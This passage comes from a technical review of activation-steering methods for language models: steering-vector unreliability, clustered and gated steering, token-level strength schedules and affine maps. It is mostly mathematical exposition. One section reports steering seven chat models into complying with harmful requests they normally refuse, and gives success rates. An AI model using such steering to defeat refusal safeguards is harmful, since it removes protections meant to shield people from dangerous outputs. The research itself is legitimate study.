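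Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 datasets with the same Llama model. At strength 1, steering reduced the wanted answer's lead on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They counted any reduction, however small, so steering may have had almost no effect on some of these questions.

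Seven ways of writing the training prompts all gave a positive effect on average, and none was clearly best, even though the vectors they produced from the same questions could point in very different directions (cosines from 0.07 to 0.86). Rewording the training prompts is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

### What predicts success

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training data that predict which datasets will steer well. The first is agreement, the typical cosine between the steering vector $v$ and the differences $d_i$ within the individual training pairs, of which $v$ is the average:

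$$\cos(d_i, v) = \frac{d_i^{\top} v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals in datasets where the differences averaged to make the vector mostly pointed the same way. In the six least steerable datasets, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the vector. The link with effect size may be partly arithmetic, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel and leave a short average, which Braun and colleagues added without rescaling. A short vector wouldn't explain the reversals, though.

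The second predictor is class separation, measured by the discriminability index, $d'$. This is the distance between the two class means divided by the typical spread around them, after projecting every training state onto the line through the means. Datasets in which the two classes overlapped along this line were harder to steer.

A small example shows how one vector can fail. Suppose that hidden states have two numbers and that the inputs fall into two equal groups:

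| Group | Start | Target | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Second | (10, 0) | (11, −3) | (1, −3) |

The average of the two correct changes is (1, 0). Adding it brings each group only slightly closer to its target, from 3.16 units away to 3. Doubling the strength puts both groups back at 3.16, and no strength brings them closer than 3.

If three quarters of the inputs belong to the first group, the average becomes (1, 1.5). Steering with this vector roughly halves the first group's distance from its target. It helps on average, but it leaves the second group, the remaining quarter of the inputs, 4.5 units from its target, further than it started.

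With equal groups, agreement in this example is only 0.32, and $d'$ is 0.2. If both groups had needed the change (1, 0), agreement would be perfect and a constant vector would put every input exactly on target, but $d'$ would still be 0.2 because the groups start 10 units apart along the same line. Poor separation can therefore mean that the inputs differ in ways that don't matter for steering. This may be one reason the evidence on separation is mixed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* cites *What Can We Actually Steer?* as finding that separation did not consistently track steering success.

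### What low agreement does not tell us

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer master's thesis on the same 36 datasets, Braun (2025) draws the stronger conclusion that steering vectors are unreliable because a single straight direction is fundamentally too simple for a behaviour that the model represents non-linearly.

That may be right, but low agreement alone doesn't establish it. In the example, this affine map takes both groups exactly to their targets:

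$$h' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix} h + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two stored vectors, one for each group, would do equally well. If we add a third group that starts at (20, 0) and needs (1, 3) again, three stored vectors can serve all three groups, but no affine map can, because the second number has to go up, down and up again along a straight line of starting points. If there were only two groups and both started at (0, 0), no method that uses only the hidden state could tell them apart, so neither matrices nor clusters would help.

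Agreement is 0.32 in both two-group cases because it depends only on the differences, not on where the states start. It can therefore show that a constant vector fits poorly, but not whether any richer map would fit better, or which one. Braun and colleagues say they aren't sure whether their results would carry over to steering methods that use matrices.

### Keeping several vectors

The smallest change is to store several vectors and choose among them based on where the hidden state lies. If the method picks a single vector each time, tokens in the same cluster get the same vector, so the differences between them are preserved, as with one constant vector. But two similar tokens on either side of a cluster boundary can get quite different vectors. Blending the vectors avoids this abrupt change.

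Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (CHaRS), use blending. They start from the fact that a constant vector is the cheapest way to move one cloud of points onto another of the same shape (clouds with unequal covariances need a matrix). They then treat each class as several clouds:

1. Collect hidden states from source texts, such as harmful requests that the model refuses, and from target texts, such as harmless requests that it answers. Split each set into $K$ clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around $K$ centres. Call the source centres $a_i$ and the target centres $b_j$.
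2. Decide what share $P_{ij}$ of the data should move from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. The shares come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, where the cost is the squared distance between centres. A smoothing term keeps the matching from being all-or-nothing.
3. Compute the vector $b_j - a_i$ for each pair of clusters.
4. At run time, average these vectors, giving more weight to source clusters near the current hidden state:

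$$v(h) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(h,a_i)\,(b_j-a_i)}{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,k(h,a_i)}, \qquad k(h,a_i)=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-a_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The method then adds $\alpha v(h)$. With $K=1$ this is the ordinary difference in means.

The result depends heavily on the width $\sigma$, which Abdullaev and colleagues set from the median squared distance between $h$ and the centres. If we take that median as $\sigma^2$, the blend is quite soft. In the two-group example, it would give the first group about (1, 1.39) instead of the (1, 3) it needs, even though the groups start far apart.

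The main test of CHaRS steered seven chat models into complying with harmful requests. A constant vector succeeded on 74% to 95% of the 104 test requests, depending on the model, and CHaRS succeeded on one to seven more in every model. Some of this gain may come from the choice of $K$, the number of clusters. Success showed no clear trend as $K$ changed, and the score reported for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is the best among the values tried. Clustering also did little to reduce side effects. On a set of short general benchmarks, Gemma's average fell from 71.1 without steering to 51.4 with the constant vector and 52.3 with CHaRS.

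Several vectors can work worse than one if the clusters are matched poorly. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a single constant vector succeeded on 91% of requests, and CHaRS with five clusters succeeded on 95%. When Abdullaev and colleagues instead matched clusters by nearest neighbour, success fell to 77%, and when they spread each source cluster evenly over all target clusters, it fell to 42%.

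In a second test, they compared how well CHaRS and Linear-AcT, which learns an affine map, make text less toxic. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a classifier marked 4.8% of continuations as toxic without steering, 1.9% with Linear-AcT and 1.2% with CHaRS. Abdullaev and colleagues report no loss of general ability relative to Linear-AcT. However, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 9.17 without steering to 9.32 with Linear-AcT and 9.85 with CHaRS, and it was also higher with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT in the other two models. It's hard to tell how much of the drop in toxicity from Linear-AcT to CHaRS came from better directions and how much from stronger steering.

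### Picking one vector at each attention head

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, pick one vector each time instead of blending. They also steer at a different place. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, each of which produces its own short list of numbers before the layer adds the results to the residual stream. IDEEA changes those lists, and only in the heads where a probe best distinguishes, say, truthful from untruthful answers. For each such head:

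1. Split the truthful and the untruthful examples into the same number of clusters, from two to six.
2. Pair each untruthful cluster with one truthful cluster. Of all possible pairings, keep the one whose vectors agree most with one another. Six clusters allow 720 pairings, so a computer can try them all.
3. At each token, choose one of the vectors. The "nearest-cluster" rule takes the one that belongs to the closest centre. The "min-perp" rule takes the one with the smallest part at right angles to the head's current output, in order to preserve as much of that output's content as possible.
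4. Scale the chosen vector and add it.

The main test used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Two judge models rated each answer, and the combined score rewards answers that are both truthful and informative. The table compares the min-perp rule with Inference-Time Intervention, which adds one constant vector per head, and with Spectral Editing of Activations, which applies the same pair of projections to every input.

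| Model | Unsteered | One vector per head | IDEEA, min-perp | Spectral Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.785 | 0.873 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.815 | 0.727 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.572 | 0.271 |

Wang and colleagues report that IDEEA came first on four of the six models, counting the better of its two rules on each. They report an average gain over the unsteered model of 34.2% for min-perp and 17.4% for Spectral Editing. The smallest Gemma model accounts for most of the difference between these averages, because its unsteered score is so low that min-perp more than doubles it. On the other five models, the average gain is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for Spectral Editing. The constant vector also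 beat min-perp on two models. Choosing the edit for each input helps in some models, but a single matrix-based edit does about as well in most.

Their explanation is that truthful answers come in several kinds, such as confident claims, careful hedges and refusals, and that one constant vector tends to push the model into refusing. The figures for Llama 2 don't quite fit this explanation, because refusals fell from 36.5% to 30.6% under the constant vector, even though uninformative answers rose from 37.0% to 45.1%. Min-perp reduced uninformative answers to 15.2% and refusals to 8.1%.

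Wang and colleagues also tested two looser variants of the method. The first dropped the fixed pairing and matched each input separately to its nearest truthful and untruthful clusters, which gives up to 36 possible vectors instead of six. It scored below the nearest-cluster rule on all six models. The second also allowed the two classes to have different numbers of clusters, and it scored lower still on all six. The fixed pairing keeps the vectors close to a common direction, and the method seems to depend on that constraint.

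On other tasks, the advantage over constant vectors was smaller or less certain. When Llama 3 was used to turn left-leaning political statements into right-leaning ones, min-perp succeeded 50.6% of the time and Contrastive Activation Addition 45.6%. That gap is smaller than the reported uncertainty of either figure.

Neither paper's main results show how many inputs steering moved the wrong way. An average can rise just because inputs that already responded well respond even better, so we don't know whether clustering helps the third of inputs that moved the wrong way in the tests by Braun and colleagues.

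### Can we predict which inputs will fail?

Cluster methods assume that similar inputs need similar pushes. The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis gives a reason to doubt that grouping similar inputs is enough. It keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but drops the assumption that unrelated concepts have directions at right angles. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so if a model has more concepts than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

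Take one input, and subtract its hidden state from the state for a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The result is that input's axis, the ideal direction for steering it. A shared steering vector $v$ has a part along this axis and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = v_{\text{axis}} + v_{\perp}$$

According to the hypothesis, $v_{\text{axis}}$ moves the text steadily towards the concept, while the effect of $v_{\perp}$ depends on where it points in a plane across the axis. In some sectors of the plane it brings the concept out at a lower strength, and in others it delays or suppresses it. (The axis and the plane across it give the cylinder of the name.)

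Once we know the axis, we can calculate the length of $v_{\perp}$ but not the sector, because different mixtures of overlapping concepts can add up to the same axis. If the hypothesis is right, we can therefore measure how reliable a vector is on average, but we can't tell from these two vectors which inputs it will fail on. The breaking strengths that the same research gives for different token positions are likewise limits for most outputs and may not hold for a particular input.

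*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* tests these predictions on 100 concepts with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In one experiment, the researchers shrank $v_{\perp}$ from full length to zero in 25 steps. As it shrank, it took a higher steering strength to make the concept appear and to make the text break down, as predicted. But shrinking $v_{\perp}$ also shortens the whole steering vector, which would have both effects anyway, and the procedure doesn't appear to correct for this.

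Another experiment compared pairs of inputs under the same vector. If the axis determined the sector, inputs with similar axes should show the concept at similar strengths. In the Gemma model, the correlation was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against being able to predict failures from the training differences alone, though noise in judging when a concept first appears would also weaken the correlation.

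The proof of unpredictability covers only predictions from the axis and the steering vector, so it does not show that state-dependent interventions will fail. CHaRS and IDEEA also read the current hidden state, which can be very different for two inputs with the same axis.

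## Varying the strength from token to token

CHaRS and IDEEA give different hidden states different vectors. A simpler remedy keeps one direction $v$ and changes only how hard to push:

$$h' = h + \alpha(h,t)\,v$$

The strength may depend on the hidden state $h$, the token's position $t$, or both. In the cheese example, the difficulty is finding a rule that distinguishes the noun position from the verb position.

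### Schedules that use only the position

The oldest rules ignore the hidden state. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, compared three of them on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model. For an answer of $M$ tokens and a chosen strength $c$:

- "Start" uses $c$ at the first token and zero afterwards.
- "Fixed" uses $c$ at every token.
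- "Dim" lowers the strength in a straight line, $\alpha_t = c\left(1 - \frac{t-1}{M-1}\right)$.

The reason for lowering it is that the words already written carry the property, so later tokens need less help. (The vectors also differ from step to step, because the researchers averaged the examples separately at each step, so the direction isn't strictly fixed.)

Steering only at the start (Start) mostly failed. Asked in English for two types of desert biome and steered towards Italian, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", and then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". *One Token Can Be Enough* found that steering briefly at the start keeps much of the control, but that evidently doesn't hold for every property.

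Fixed produced a proper Italian answer at strength 1 and a meaningless string of Italian words at strength 4. Dim kept the effect with lower perplexity at the same $c$. But its average strength is only $c/2$, so some of the improvement may come from weaker steering overall rather than from how the strength is distributed across tokens. No schedule suited every property. Dim worked at high strengths for language, but even weak steering of formality raised perplexity considerably. Scalena and colleagues therefore proposed setting the strength at each step according to how much the vectors shift the next-token probabilities.

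Their perplexity figures measure how well the steered model predicts a reference answer in the target language, not how fluent its own output is. The fluent English answer about deserts therefore counts as a rise of 26.75, and the nonsense in Italian as a rise of only 5.09.

### Steering at random

Every rule that weakens the push at some tokens also lowers the total dose. To find out whether the choice of tokens matters, we need to compare it with a random choice. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested exactly that and proposed it as a control for selective methods. At each token they flip a weighted coin:

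$$h_t' = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t = 1 \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

With $p = 1$, this is ordinary steering of every token. In a second version, one coin flip per text determines whether the whole opening window (32 or 64 tokens) is steered or none of it is.

The direction comes from a **sparse autoencoder**, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. The researchers combined into one the directions of the ten features that differed most between texts with and without the property. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to continue toxic prompts less toxically and neutral text in a fearful or sad tone.

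They first swept the strength $\alpha$ with $p = 1$. As $\alpha$ grew, the effect rose and then levelled off, while perplexity and repetition stayed stable at first and then climbed sharply. For each task they chose the strength just below the point where that climb began. The chosen strengths for toxicity, fear and sadness were 2, 2.5 and 2 in Llama, and 35, 30 and 35 in Gemma. They used these strengths for every $p$, without retuning them for the sparser settings.

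In Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. The emotions needed $p = 0.7$ to keep over 75% of their gain. The printed results for Gemma show the same contrast more strongly:

| $p$ | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in probability of fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

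Halfway down the table, the reduction in toxicity has reached 90% of its final size, but the effect on fear has reached only 43%. The toxicity results support Eshraghi and colleagues' conclusion that steering every token is largely unnecessary. For fear in Gemma, however, the effect grew slightly faster than in proportion to $p$, so steering the extra tokens substantially strengthened it.

Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with $p$ in the Gemma toxicity test. The coin flip uses no information about the token, so any fluency it saves must come from a smaller or less regular dose. A constant vector at a lower strength would also give a smaller dose, but the study doesn't compare the two directly. The constant vector might do less damage, because in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, damage at small strengths grows with the square of the strength. A push of $\alpha$ at a fraction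 $p$ of the tokens then does damage proportional to $p\alpha^2$. A push of $p\alpha$ at every token has the same average strength but does damage proportional to $p^2\alpha^2$, which is half as much when $p = 0.5$.

The cheese example is consistent with this at high strength. An offset of 8 at half the positions, chosen at random, gives "cheese" a 63% chance where we want it and a 48% chance where we don't. An offset of 4 everywhere gives 95% and 27%, which is better on both counts. This arithmetic leaves out attention, which could let an occasional strong push influence later unsteered tokens, so the question needs an experiment. In the fear task, though, the best strength rose as $p$ fell, which suggests that the total dose matters a good deal.

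How the dose is distributed can matter too. Steering the first 32 tokens in 90% of Gemma's texts covered 27% of all tokens and cut toxicity by 0.230. Steering the first 64 in half of the texts covered about as many (26%) but cut toxicity by only 0.108, probably because the other half got no steering. The coin flip, which steered 29% of tokens, cut it by 0.193. For fear, both windows did better than the coin flip at these shares of tokens.

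All of these runs also used three safeguards for fluency. The first rescales the steered state to its original length, the second limits the state's component along $v$ to between 0 and 40, and the third penalises words that the model has already used. On a subset of the Gemma toxicity task, using all three lowered perplexity from roughly 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third of its previous level. The researchers didn't test the safeguards separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

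The limit on the component also makes the comparison less clean, because even the version that steers every token has a strength that varies by token. With a strength of 35 and a ceiling of 40, a Gemma state whose component along $v$ starts above about 5 gets less than the full push (ignoring rescaling). The safeguards apply with any $p$, so a method said to improve fluency by choosing its tokens well should be tested against a baseline with these safeguards.

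### Gates on a detected feature

A gate switches the push on where a detector finds some feature of the text and off elsewhere. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to change the language in which a model continues a text. Suppose that we want to go from French to Japanese:

1. Compute a difference-in-means vector from French to Japanese text.
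2. Among the features of a sparse autoencoder, find the two whose average activation is most specific to French.
3. At each token, add the vector only if those features are active.

The gate responds to context as well as to the word. Putting a Spanish phrase before a French noun weakened the French features on that noun. So once the model has switched to Japanese, the French features should become inactive and the steering should stop automatically.

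The tests covered nine languages in three models, and compared a gated vector at three consecutive layers with an ungated one at a single layer. The first number in each cell is the success rate in per cent. The second is the cross-entropy loss on text in other languages, where lower is better:

| Model and language | Ungated, one layer | Gated, three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B, Spanish | 82.2 / 4.1 | 96.2 / 3.4 |
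| Llama 8B, French | 86.8 / 3.5 | 96.1 / 2.7 |
| Gemma 2B, Chinese | 84.7 / 5.2 | 71.9 / 4.3 |
| Llama 8B, Vietnamese | 85.0 / 3.6 | 94.8 / 4.7 |
| Gemma 9B, Thai | 88.7 / 4.6 | 85.6 / 4.9 |

The first two rows are typical. The gate improved both numbers in 20 of the 27 cases and lowered the loss on other languages in 25. On average, that loss fell by about 0.7, which roughly halves the perplexity. Both numbers got worse only for Thai in the larger Gemma model. The results don't include a row for the unsteered model, so we can't tell how much harm remains.

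The two methods differ in the number of layers as well as in the gate. Deng and colleagues explain the difference in layers with another test, in which they tried to make the model misidentify a text's language. The ungated vector worked less well as they added it at more layers, while the gated one worked better. A gate may therefore allow more steering in total, as long as the steering is applied to the right tokens.

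### Strength in proportion to the distance from a boundary

A yes-or-no gate gives every token it selects the same push, even if some need only a little. A probe can determine how large a push each token gets. It gives each hidden state a score $s(h) = w^{\top}h + b$, which is zero at the boundary between the probe's two classes. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) describes MERA, a 2025 method by Hedström and colleagues, as scaling the push in proportion to the state's distance from this boundary, with a margin chosen by cross-validation.

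The formula follows if we ask for the smallest push that brings a state up to the margin. Let a high score mean that the state has the wanted property, and let $m$ be the score we require. A push $\delta$ changes the score by $w^{\top}\delta$, so we need

$$w^{\top}\delta = m - s(h)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w^{\top}\delta$ is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, with equality only when $\delta$ points along $w$. The shortest sufficient push therefore points along $w$ and has length $(m - s(h))/\lVert w\rVert$. States that already reach the margin need nothing, which gives

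$$h' = h + \alpha(h)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad \alpha(h) = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\; m - s(h)\bigr)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

The second number in the earlier hidden states (4, 1) and (1, 3) tracks how positive the text is. If that number must be at least 5, the rule adds 4 to it for the first token and 2 for the second, giving (4, 5) and (1, 5). A third token at (2, 6) already meets the minimum, so it doesn't change.

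The rule applies an affine map that gives every token it steers the same score, so it has the same drawback that the zeroing matrix and offset had on these two states.

Two other features could limit this method. The push has no upper bound, so a state with an extreme score gets an extreme push, even if the score is wrong. The method must also use the probe's own $w$ as its direction, and in Im and Li's comparison, a vector from a probe steered worse than the difference in means.

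### Learned gates

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, whose work first appeared in December 2025, object to methods that choose one strength for a whole input. Their example is a controller network by Hegazy and colleagues (2025), which predicts a strength from the input and then applies it to every token. Their own method, DSAS, computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each token at each steered layer:

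$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta^{\top}h + b)}}, \qquad h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

Here $T$ is any steering method. If $T(h) = h + \lambda v$, the result is $h + \lambda g(h)v$, so the strength varies between 0 and $\lambda$. The gate $g$ is a probe trained on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The individual tokens had no labels, so the researchers trained the probe on the average hidden state of each sentence and then applied it token by token.

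The main test measured the toxicity of continuations. For each method, the researchers picked the strength that lowered toxicity most while raising perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lowering the score on MMLU, the broad knowledge exam, by at most 3%. The table gives toxicity in per cent:

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Difference in means, every token | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
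| Difference in means, gated | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Probe direction, every token | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| Probe direction, MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| Probe direction, gated | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| One decision per input (CAST) | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

The strength of the ungated vectors could also be lowered, so lower strength alone can't explain the gate's advantage. The table also shows that the choice of direction can matter as much as the rule for setting the strength. A plain difference in means slightly outperforms MERA in two of the three models, although MERA outperforms a constant vector along a probe's direction in all three.

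The evidence against making one decision for a whole input is weaker. CAST, which decides once per input whether to steer at all, does badly in Gemma but comes second in the larger Qwen model. CAST also uses a different detector from DSAS, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the strength within an input. That would require comparing DSAS with a version that averages its gate over the input and applies that average to every token.

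Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, learn the gates and the vectors together. Their method, MAT-Steer, handles several attributes at once, such as truthfulness, toxicity and bias. Each attribute $k$ has its own vector $v_k$ and its own gate $g_k$ of the same form as above:

$$h' = h + \sum_k g_k(h)\,v_k$$

MAT-Steer acts on the tokens of the question, at one layer. Training moves the whole distribution of undesirable states, after steering, towards that of desirable states. Other penalties keep the gates near zero on states that are already desirable, limit how many gates open on undesirable ones, and push the vectors towards right angles with each other so that they interfere less. After steering, MAT-Steer rescales each state to its original length. In a question like "How has immigration harmed the job market?",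 the bias gate should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the".

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 49.9% to 61.9%, compared with 52.7% for Inference-Time Intervention. Better vectors could account for most of that difference. In tests of single components, learning the vectors without the penalties gave 53.8%. Adding the penalty for opening too many gates raised this to 56.7%, the largest gain from any one penalty. Leaving out the rescaling lowered the full method's score to 59.9%.

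One comparison should have isolated the effect of choosing which tokens to steer. On TruthfulQA, steering random tokens scored 54.4%, steering all tokens scored 58.1%, and using the gate scored 61.9%. But in the paper's February 2025 version, the unsteered scores in this comparison match those given elsewhere for a Qwen model, and the gate's scores match those for Llama. The comparison seems to mix two models, so we can't attribute the 3.8-point gain over steering all tokens to the gate.

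### Wrong directions and wrong detections

No choice of strength can correct the direction. If a token needs the change $d$, the best possible strength along $v$ still leaves an error of

$$\lVert d\rVert\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(d, v)}$$

In the earlier example with two equal groups, this error is 3 units, which the constant vector already achieves, so varying the strength doesn't help. With unequal groups, the constant vector pushes the smaller group away from its target. A gate could prevent this by closing for that group, but it wouldn't produce the wanted behaviour. The gate would also have to detect when steering will backfire, while the gates above detect other things, such as whether the text is toxic or French.

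In a demonstration by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, a gate opened on the right prompt, but the steered text made little sense. They steered a model away from bananas using the difference in means between banana sentences and refusals. On an unrelated fairy tale, the ungated vector produced text about programming, while the gated one continued the story about an old man. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, the gate opened and the bananas disappeared, but the monkey now "lives in the file". The gated run used twice the strength of the ungated one, which may have contributed to the problem as much as the vector's direction did.

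The detector also makes mistakes. The DSAS gate classified 76% to 80% of 600 new comments correctly, depending on the model. It was less reliable at finding the toxic words within a toxic comment. A toxic token got a higher gate value than a harmless one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For example, suppose that 2% of tokens need steering, and a yes-or-no gate is right 80% of the time, both for tokens that need it and for those that don't. The gate steers 1.6% of all tokens correctly and 19.6% by mistake, so it steers about twelve tokens needlessly for each one it steers correctly. This is still far better than steering the same share of tokens at random, which would reach only 21% of the tokens that need steering, compared with the gate's 80%.

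A soft gate does less harm than a hard one when its detector is uninformative, but not when the detector is confidently wrong. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to their gate's training data, the gate's values settled around 0.5 everywhere, which amounts to the original steering method at half strength.

A gate's errors can also be concentrated in the cases that matter most. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) used a probe to decide when to steer a model towards admitting that it doesn't know an answer. On questions that the model got wrong while unsure, gated steering produced larger gains than an ungated difference in means with equal side effects (29 against 25 percentage points in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen and 17 against 15 in Gemma). But the probe flagged these errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than errors that the model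 made with confidence, so the gate is more likely to leave confident mistakes unsteered.

One way to hedge against missed cases is to never close the gate completely. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers visual question-answering models towards abstaining, centres its gate halfway between the typical readings for questions that the model should and shouldn't answer. It also offers an optional minimum strength. If this is zero, a question that the detector misses gets almost no steering. Raising it adds some steering for every question, including answerable ones, where the gate was meant to prevent needless refusals.

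## Affine maps computed from means and covariances

An affine map $h' = Wh + b$ can change both the strength and the direction of steering, whereas a gate changes only the strength. The method that takes the least compute is to calculate $W$ and $b$ from two sets of hidden states, without any training. *Representation Surgery* derives the best $W$ and $b$ under two different requirements, one of which gives the constant steering vector.

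Let $c$ be the unwanted property and $c'$ the wanted one, for example toxicity and harmlessness. The hidden states of text with these properties have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_{c'}$ and covariances $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_{c'}$. The aim is to change the toxic states as little as possible, measured by average squared distance, and to leave the harmless states unchanged.

### If only the means must match

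Suppose steering only has to give the toxic states the same mean as the harmless ones. This condition comes from concept erasure, which removes a property from the hidden states. If two classes have the same mean, no linear probe can tell them apart better than chance.

Matching the means requires $W\mu_c + b = \mu_{c'}$, so $b = \mu_{c'} - W\mu_c$. The change to a state is then

$$h' - h = (\mu_{c'} - \mu_c) + (W - I)(h - \mu_c)$$

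The first part is the same for every state, and the second averages to zero over the toxic states. When we square the change and average it, the cross term therefore vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h' - h\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_{c'} - \mu_c\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\bigl[(W - I)\,\Sigma_c\,(W - I)^{\top}\bigr]$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it can't be negative, and it is zero when $W = I$. The map that changes activations least therefore adds the constant vector $\mu_{c'} - \mu_c$, the difference in means at strength 1.

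This proof doesn't assume Gaussian clouds or equal covariances. The conclusion also holds when the comparison includes nonlinear methods, because any method that matches the means must change the states by $\mu_{c'} - \mu_c$ on average, and the average squared length of a set of changes is never less than the squared length of their average.

But matching the means may not be enough. In the earlier example with two equal groups, adding (1, 0) matches the means and still leaves every state 3 units from its target.

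### If the covariances must match too

An affine map changes the covariance of the toxic states to $W\Sigma_c W^{\top}$, so matching covariances adds the condition

$$W\Sigma_c W^{\top} = \Sigma_{c'}$$

Many matrices satisfy it, and we want the one that changes the states least. Expanding the trace above and using the new condition gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h' - h\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu_{c'} - \mu_c\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{c'} - 2\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_c)$$

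Only the last term depends on $W$, so we need the largest possible $\operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_c)$.

1. Let $M = \Sigma_c^{1/2} W \Sigma_c^{1/2}$, where $\Sigma_c^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix, with no negative eigenvalues, whose square is $\Sigma_c$. Then $\operatorname{tr} M = \operatorname{tr}(W\Sigma_c)$, and the condition becomes $MM^{\top} = K$ with $K = \Sigma_c^{1/2}\Sigma_{c'}\Sigma_c^{1/2}$.
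2. Every $M$ that meets this condition has the form $K^{1/2}Q$, where $Q$ is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.
3. Choose coordinates in which $K^{1/2}$ is diagonal, with entries $k_i \ge 0$. The trace of $K^{1/2}Q$ is then $\sum_i k_i Q_{ii}$. No entry of $Q$ can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when $Q = I$.
4. Hence $M = K^{1/2}$. Undoing step 1 gives

$$W = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\bigl(\Sigma_c^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{c'}\,\Sigma_c^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\Sigma_c^{-1/2}, \qquad b = \mu_{c'} - W\mu_c$$

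*Representation Surgery* calls this map MiMiC, for "minimally modified counterfactuals". It says in an appendix that the conditions alone determine $W$ and that minimising the distance is irrelevant. That can't be right, because step 2 leaves $Q$ free, but the formula is correct.

For example, let $\mu_c = (0, 0)$, $\mu_{c'} = (3, 0)$, $\Sigma_c = \operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$ and $\Sigma_{c'} = I$. Then $K = \operatorname{diag}(4, 1)$, which gives $W = \operatorname{diag}(\tfrac12, 1)$ and $b = (3, 0)$.

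| Toxic state | After the affine map | After the constant vector |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

Both states start one standard deviation from the toxic mean. The affine map puts them one standard deviation from the harmless mean, while the constant vector puts them two standard deviations away. The average squared change is 10 for the affine map and 9 for the constant vector. The matrix $\operatorname{diag}(-\tfrac12, 1)$ would match the covariances equally well, but it swaps the two sides of the cloud and raises the average squared change to 18.

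The affine map also reduces the distance between the two states from 4 to 2, which weakens any other information that this distance conveyed to the later layers.

When the covariances are equal, $K = \Sigma_c^2$, so $W = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\Sigma_c\Sigma_c^{-1/2} = I$ and the map again just adds a constant vector, even if the shared covariance isn't isotropic.

### The link to optimal transport

A Gaussian cloud is fully described by its mean and covariance, so if both clouds are Gaussian, a map that matches the two statistics moves the whole toxic cloud onto the harmless one. *Representation Surgery* credits Knott and Smith (1984) with the proof that the same formula does this with the lowest average squared distance, which makes it the optimal transport map.

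The part of that cost that comes from the covariances is

$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_c + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{c'} - 2\operatorname{tr}K^{1/2}$$

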